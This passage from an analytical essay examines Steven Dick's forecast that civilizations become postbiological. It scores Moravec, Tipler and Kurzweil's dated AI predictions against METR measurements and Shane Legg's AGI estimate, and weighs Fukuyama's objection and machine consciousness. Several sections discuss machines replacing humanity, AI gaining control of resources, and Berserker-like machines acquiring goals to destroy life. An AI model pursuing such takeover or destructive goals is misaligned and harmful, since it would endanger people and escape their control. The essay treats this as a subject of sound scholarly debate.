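Dick's 2003 reference list has nothing by three of the best-known writers associated with transhumanism, the movement a reader might expect a forecast like his to come from. They are Max More, a philosopher who helped to organize the movement, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of a technological singularity. The list does include Francis Fukuyama's book against a "posthuman future".

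Some transhumanist ideas still reached Dick through Moravec and Kurzweil, whom transhumanists admire. But he cites the two men's predictions as those of robotics and AI pioneers, and does not take up the movement's case that people should want such a future. This fits his own argument, which he built from astronomy and cultural evolution, adding AI forecasts where he needed them.

Dick's 2018 book differs on one of the three. He cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses machines far more intelligent than people and the dangers they pose, and the book's index includes brain emulation and "runaway" AI. This brings him closer to writers on AI risk, though hardly to transhumanism as a movement. He also kept the Intelligence Principle, which the index lists too.

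### The dated forecasts in 2026

Butler, MacGowan and Ordway gave no dates, so nobody can say that they are late. The others can be compared with events.

| Forecast | Due | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a supercomputer with the computing power of a brain | About 2010 | Reached early in the 2000s |
| Moravec: a personal computer with the same power | About 2030 | Reached in the 2010s, with a graphics card |
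| Moravec: general-purpose robots in factories and some homes | 2000–2010 | Missed |
| Moravec: robots that learn on the job and work everywhere | 2010–2020 | Missed |
| Tipler: a machine as intelligent as a person | About 2025–2033 | Still open |
| Kurzweil: machines at the human level | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Moravec: robots with the general competence of people | 2030–2040 | Not yet due |

Hardware advanced sooner than forecast, but robots have taken longer. The forecasts of general intelligence look much better now than they did in 2003. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months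 on its largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Moravec's thousandfold hardware gain every twenty years is a doubling every two years. AI ability, by METR's measure, has lately doubled nearly seven times as often, although the two scales measure different things.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for a system that can do, roughly, the mental tasks people typically can. If such a system arrives by then, Tipler's "thirty-odd years" will have been a very good guess. But Legg's figure is also a forecast, and it leaves about one chance in three that no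 such system will arrive in time.

Moravec may turn out to be right about the date but wrong about how AI would develop. In 1989 he thought artificial neural networks were best at simple learning, like that of slugs, and he expected robots that see and move to be the first to solve the hardest problems. Today's leading models are neural networks trained mostly on text, and they became good at software before robots became good at housework. Moravec had identified part of the reason himself, observing that reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement, which evolution has been improving for hundreds of millions of years. Clarke had likewise expected gardeners and handymen to keep their jobs longer than office workers.

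METR's measurements and Legg's estimate are of little use for predicting what will happen to people. A model's ability to finish tasks of a day or more does not show that anyone can scan a living brain, and nobody has uploaded a human being. The surgery Moravec imagined would require instruments that can record a working brain layer by layer and a thorough understanding of how the brain is built. Faster software might help scientists develop both, but it would not settle whether the patient survives.

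Machines could surpass people in ability without replacing them. Replacement would also require the machines to gain control of resources, or people to hand over that control or stop having children. In Moravec's own forecast for 2050, robots outperform people at every job that matters to the economy, but people still own the robots, tax them and vote on what they may do.

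## Whether Dick welcomes, fears or describes a machine future

Dick says much more about whether machines will replace people than about whether he wants them to. He usually just describes the change, but he sometimes warns about it or shows some sympathy for it, and he once answers a critic who wants governments to prevent something much milder.

### Three destinies

Dick comes closest to discussing this question directly in *Cosmic Evolution*, his essay in *Cosmos and Culture* (2009). He describes three possible outcomes of cosmic evolution and what each would mean for humans. He thinks humans have only a few possible destinies, "whether we like it or not".

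In a physical universe, life is extremely rare, so its future may depend on how well people look after Earth and whether they move to another star before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. They could keep moving until galaxies stop forming stars, in about 100 trillion years. In a biological universe, intelligence is common, so people will almost certainly interact with extraterrestrials and may join a "galactic club" for increasing knowledge. In a postbiological universe, cultural evolution has already led from biological beings to artificial ones.

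Dick describes people settling a physical universe or joining a club of civilizations in a biological one, but he gives them no role in a postbiological one. He writes that a postbiological universe would have sweeping implications for the destiny of life on Earth, and that nobody can yet say how artificial beings, from Earth or elsewhere, would use their intelligence.

This scheme is less useful for forecasting humanity's future than it looks, because Dick sorts the destinies by what has already happened elsewhere. Humans could replace themselves with machines even if they are alone in the galaxy, or stay biological even if the galaxy is full of artificial minds.

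Dick avoids taking sides. "Whether one relishes or opposes the idea of a universe dominated by machines," he writes, the transition presents many moral dilemmas and makes the old question of destiny and free will more urgent. He does not list the dilemmas, but they might include whether most of a society may make such a change for everyone, including those who object, and what people would owe to machines that could suffer.

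Even if the universe imposes one of the three outcomes, Dick expects people to have "great scope for choice and free will" within it. He quotes the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who wrote in 1949 that humans are the first species with increasing power to influence their own evolution. Simpson thought it would be rash to predict what they would choose. He hoped they would choose what is good and right for them, and he held everyone responsible for working out what that is.

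It is hard to see how Dick can agree with Simpson and also keep his 2003 forecast that a civilization more than 1,000 years old will almost certainly have become artificial. Simpson considered this kind of prediction rash. Dick had also argued that any society that declines to improve its intelligence will suffer in competition. Perhaps people can choose only how machines replace them, for example by deciding what the machines will value. Dick does not suggest this, and it would be a much smaller freedom than the one Simpson had in mind.

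### Asimov's robots and Saberhagen's Berserkers

In 2003 Dick had been more specific about the dangers. He expected artificial beings to be effectively immortal, since they could repair themselves and pass everything they knew to improved successors. He also expected them to tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. These advantages would let them do "great good or evil" over a far larger region than biological beings can.

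Dick takes his example of good machines from Isaac Asimov's novels, in which some robots travel the galaxy trying to influence events for the better. Asimov's laws of robotics require the robots to obey humans and forbid them to let humanity come to harm. Dick's example of evil machines is Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which are nearly sentient and have orders to find and destroy all life. He adds that a real artificial intelligence might acquire such a purpose from its makers or through its own evolution. He also mentions the physicist and novelist David Brin, who pointed out in 1983 that such deadly probes would explain why nobody has heard from aliens.

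These examples show that Dick does not expect machines to become kinder as they become more intelligent. He writes that how they use their intelligence is presumably a question of values, as it is for humans. But he does not estimate which kind of machine is more likely or ask how a civilization could ensure it builds the better kind. In both stories, much depends on what the makers told the machines to do, so Dick could naturally have discussed here what human engineers should do. Instead, he moves on to Arthur C. Clarke's fiction and then to the search for aliens.

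### Fukuyama's objection and Dick's reply

In the 2003 paper, Dick also considers whether people might refuse a postbiological future. He thinks Moravec and Kurzweil, who look forward to the change, may underestimate the "moral and ethical brakes" on technology. He notes that Americans have fought bitterly over abortion, a controversy that is minor compared with replacing the species.

Dick's example of a determined opponent is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that governments should regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. He worried about genetic engineering, longer lives, and drugs and other techniques that control behavior. Dick calls biotechnology "relatively tame compared to the possibilities of AI", so anyone who accepts Fukuyama's case presumably has even more reason to worry about AI.

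Dick replies that Fukuyama and others who object in this way overlook cultural evolution, and that their arguments may carry less weight over time. This misses Fukuyama's point, which is that people should protect human nature. Dick answers that in the long run they may stop trying to. Both could be right, because predicting that people will stop doesn't give them a reason to stop.

Even as a prediction, the reply is uncertain. Moral objections to new technology sometimes fade. In vitro fertilization alarmed many people when the first child conceived that way was born in 1978, and it alarms far fewer now. But opposition to slavery grew stronger over the centuries, although slavery made many people rich. People got used to in vitro fertilization partly because they could see that the children were healthy, and they could have stopped if the children had not been. A society that replaces its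 own members may not be able to reverse that decision, and the objections might disappear only because the people who held them were gone.

Dick's accusation that Fukuyama ignores cultural evolution is also odd. Laws, moral codes and regulatory agencies are part of culture, and people pass them on by learning, just as they do technology. If a government banned research into artificial successors and the ban lasted, that would be cultural evolution too. Dick can treat regulation as opposed to cultural evolution only because he assumes that the pursuit of intelligence is stronger than anything else in culture.

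Someone who dreads replacement by machines could even accept Dick's forecast that moral resistance will weaken, and conclude that the resistance should be written into law before it does.

In Dick's defense, he was mainly trying to work out what most old civilizations are like. For that, it is enough if resistance usually fails eventually, and he never says that it ought to fail.

### What survives if humanity includes machines

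In 2000 Dick wrote that everyone must do what they can to prevent the destruction of *Homo sapiens*. In 2003 he suggested that "interstellar humanity" could still come about if "humanity" included artificial descendants. On the face of it, an outcome he had told readers to prevent could now fulfill his forecast.

The two statements are somewhat closer than they look. In 2000 Dick was warning about human folly, and he already allowed that humans might have robotic heirs or give way to a successor species. He may have cared mostly that something descended from humans should carry on. He also offered the new definition only conditionally, though he gave no reason to accept it.

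But destruction and replacement can be the same event. Suppose people build Berserkers that kill everyone on Earth and then spread through the galaxy. The Berserkers would be the artificial progeny of humans, so under the wider definition humanity would have reached the stars. Dick would surely not want to say so, but to avoid it he would have to add a condition about what the successors are like or how they took over.

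Stapledon insisted on fundamental values, a condition that would rule out Berserkers. Dick drew heavily on Stapledon but did not apply this condition to machines.

Some of Dick's own values might fill the gap. In the 2009 essay he proposes a "cosmotheology", a set of principles for religious thought that takes account of modern astronomy and needs no supernatural God. One principle is that humanity probably ranks near the bottom, or at best in the middle, of the universe's intelligent beings. Another is that people should have "a reverence and respect for life that includes all species in the universe". He expects humans to find this difficult, since they have fought over superficial racial and national differences.

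These principles don't necessarily mean that he would welcome artificial successors. He is calm about the idea that humans are not the best minds around, and he wants people to respect intelligence in unfamiliar bodies, but he could hold both views without wanting a superior intelligence to replace humans. Respect for all species would also have to include *Homo sapiens*, which gives him a reason to want humans to survive.

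Redefining "humanity" to include machines also does little for the people concerned. Someone who hopes to have human great-grandchildren can accept the new definition and still be just as sad if there are none.

### Looking for the human future among aliens

In 2009 Dick added a reason to search for extraterrestrials: "We may see our own future in the evolution of extraterrestrial civilizations". If astronomers found and studied an old civilization, they would have much better evidence than anyone has now about what can happen to a technological species.

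Until someone finds postbiological aliens, the ones Dick describes are not evidence about the future of humans, because he imagined them by extending trends on Earth. In the same essay he mentions that some people expect Earth to be postbiological within a few generations, and his note cites books by Moravec and Kurzweil. If a reader estimates from these trends that humans have a 60 percent chance of becoming artificial, and then concludes that many aliens probably have done so, raising the 60 percent because of those imagined aliens would count the same evidence twice.

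Dick does not make this mistake outright, because he offers the thought as a reason to search. But the mistake is easy to make, especially when he writes about what the postbiological universe would mean for life on Earth "if it has already happened" elsewhere.

Even a successful search could mislead astronomers, because they are more likely to find a civilization that has lasted a very long time than one that died young. They might learn that the transition is possible but not how many civilizations failed to reach it. Dick also thinks that artificial beings would probably not bother to signal to creatures like humans, and that the difference between their minds and ours might make communication impossible. So if he is right about the future, searching for radio messages may be a poor way to learn about it.

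### Whether anyone would be there

Dick defines his postbiological universe by intelligence and says little about whether artificial beings would have experiences. That question is one of the philosopher Susan Schneider's main subjects. She later held Dick's former astrobiology chair at the Library of Congress, and she agrees with him that the next step for life may be "post-biological", according to NASA's podcast *Gravity Assist*.

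Schneider concluded in "Alien Minds", a chapter in a 2015 book that Dick edited, that superintelligent aliens would probably be conscious, although nobody could be certain. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Schneider cites in *Superintelligent AI and the Postbiological Cosmos Approach* (2017), imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behavior and beliefs stay the same throughout. If consciousness faded, the person would at some point sincerely report seeing bright red while experiencing only a dull pink, although nothing was wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness probably survives the replacement.

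If he is right, that is good news for anyone who undergoes the surgery Moravec imagined. But the argument covers only machines that copy a brain's organization in fine detail, and the machines that succeed humanity may have a completely different design.

Schneider was more doubtful about machine consciousness in her book *Artificial You* (2019). Humans seem to need conscious attention mostly for new or difficult tasks. An experienced driver, for example, can follow a familiar route while hardly noticing it. A superintelligence might be an expert at nearly everything and so have little use for consciousness. She recommended waiting for better evidence before deciding whether machines can be conscious.

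Whether the machines are conscious matters for Dick because in 2000 he adopted Stapledon's goal of advancing "the spirit", which included love of what is lovely in the universe as well as awareness of it. A galaxy of unconscious machines could be full of intelligence but have neither. It would still be a postbiological universe by Dick's definition, and the machines could still be "humanity" by his wider definition of the word.

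### Whether people can steer

Ćirković, the astronomer who adopted Dick's Intelligence Principle as a premise, also published *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom in 2008, a collection of essays on disasters that could kill much or all of humanity. In a chapter on artificial intelligence, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI's goals will depend on how people design it. He wanted researchers to learn how to give a machine good goals before anyone builds a very powerful one.

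An editor need not agree with every chapter, but there would be little point in studying how to reduce such risks if people could not affect them. Ćirković's example shows that someone can expect intelligence to keep increasing and still think human decisions in the meantime matter a great deal. Dick could have said the same, and he came close to saying so when he quoted Simpson.

### What he said later

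Dick was still describing the idea in neutral terms in the Library of Congress's *Astrobiology Chair Steven Dick Discusses Research, Tenure at the Library* (2014), where he asked whether biological life might be "just a passing phase in the universe". His opinions about policy concerned the discovery of life. He said scientists had some rules for handling alien microbes, but their only rules for intelligent life were to confirm the discovery and then tell everyone. He wanted elected officials, scientists, humanists and theologians to work on the problem together.

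His 2018 book had the same focus. NASA describes it as a study of how discovering life beyond Earth might affect society. He cites Bostrom in it, so he knew some of the literature on AI risk by then.

Dick gives the clearest account of his attitude in *Steven Dick* (2020), an interview by the oral historian Jon Phillips for the American Institute of Physics. Phillips reminded him that biologists and anthropologists of 50 to 75 years earlier had insisted that humanity could choose the direction of its cultural evolution, and could choose a dead end. Dick answered that he did not discuss the matter in terms of choice. He had been thinking about the Drake equation and where evolution might lead given enough time. He said that other civilizations might have taken the path to artificial intelligence and that people ought to think about it, but he was not saying whether that path was good or bad.

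Simpson was one of the biologists of that period, so in 2020 Dick set aside the tradition he had quoted with approval in 2009. He was speaking off the cuff about work from years before, and he may not have meant to take back what he had written. Still, his answer fits the 2003 paper much better than the passage on free will does.

He sounded a little more worried elsewhere in the interview. He said that if artificial intelligence became much more intelligent than people, there would be a kind of Darwinian struggle, and he wondered where that would leave humans. He also said he was not advocating eugenics when he spoke of improving intelligence. He doubted Kurzweil's view that the change would come within a generation, and said this doubt could be seen as optimistic or pessimistic, depending on one's point of view. He gave the interview two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is not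 a reliable guide to what he would say about the AI systems of 2026.

Dick proposes no rules for artificial intelligence in his essays of 2000, 2003 and 2009 or in the two interviews. The 2003 essay asks for closer ties between AI research and SETI, but to understand alien minds better rather than to make machines safe.

Yet one of his own arguments is a good reason to take more interest in the subject. He told Phillips that people should prepare for the discovery of extraterrestrial life because, as with any contingency plan, the event may be unlikely but would have a very large effect. He considers it almost certain that machines will replace humans if civilization lasts long enough, and this would affect people at least as much as a radio signal from another star.
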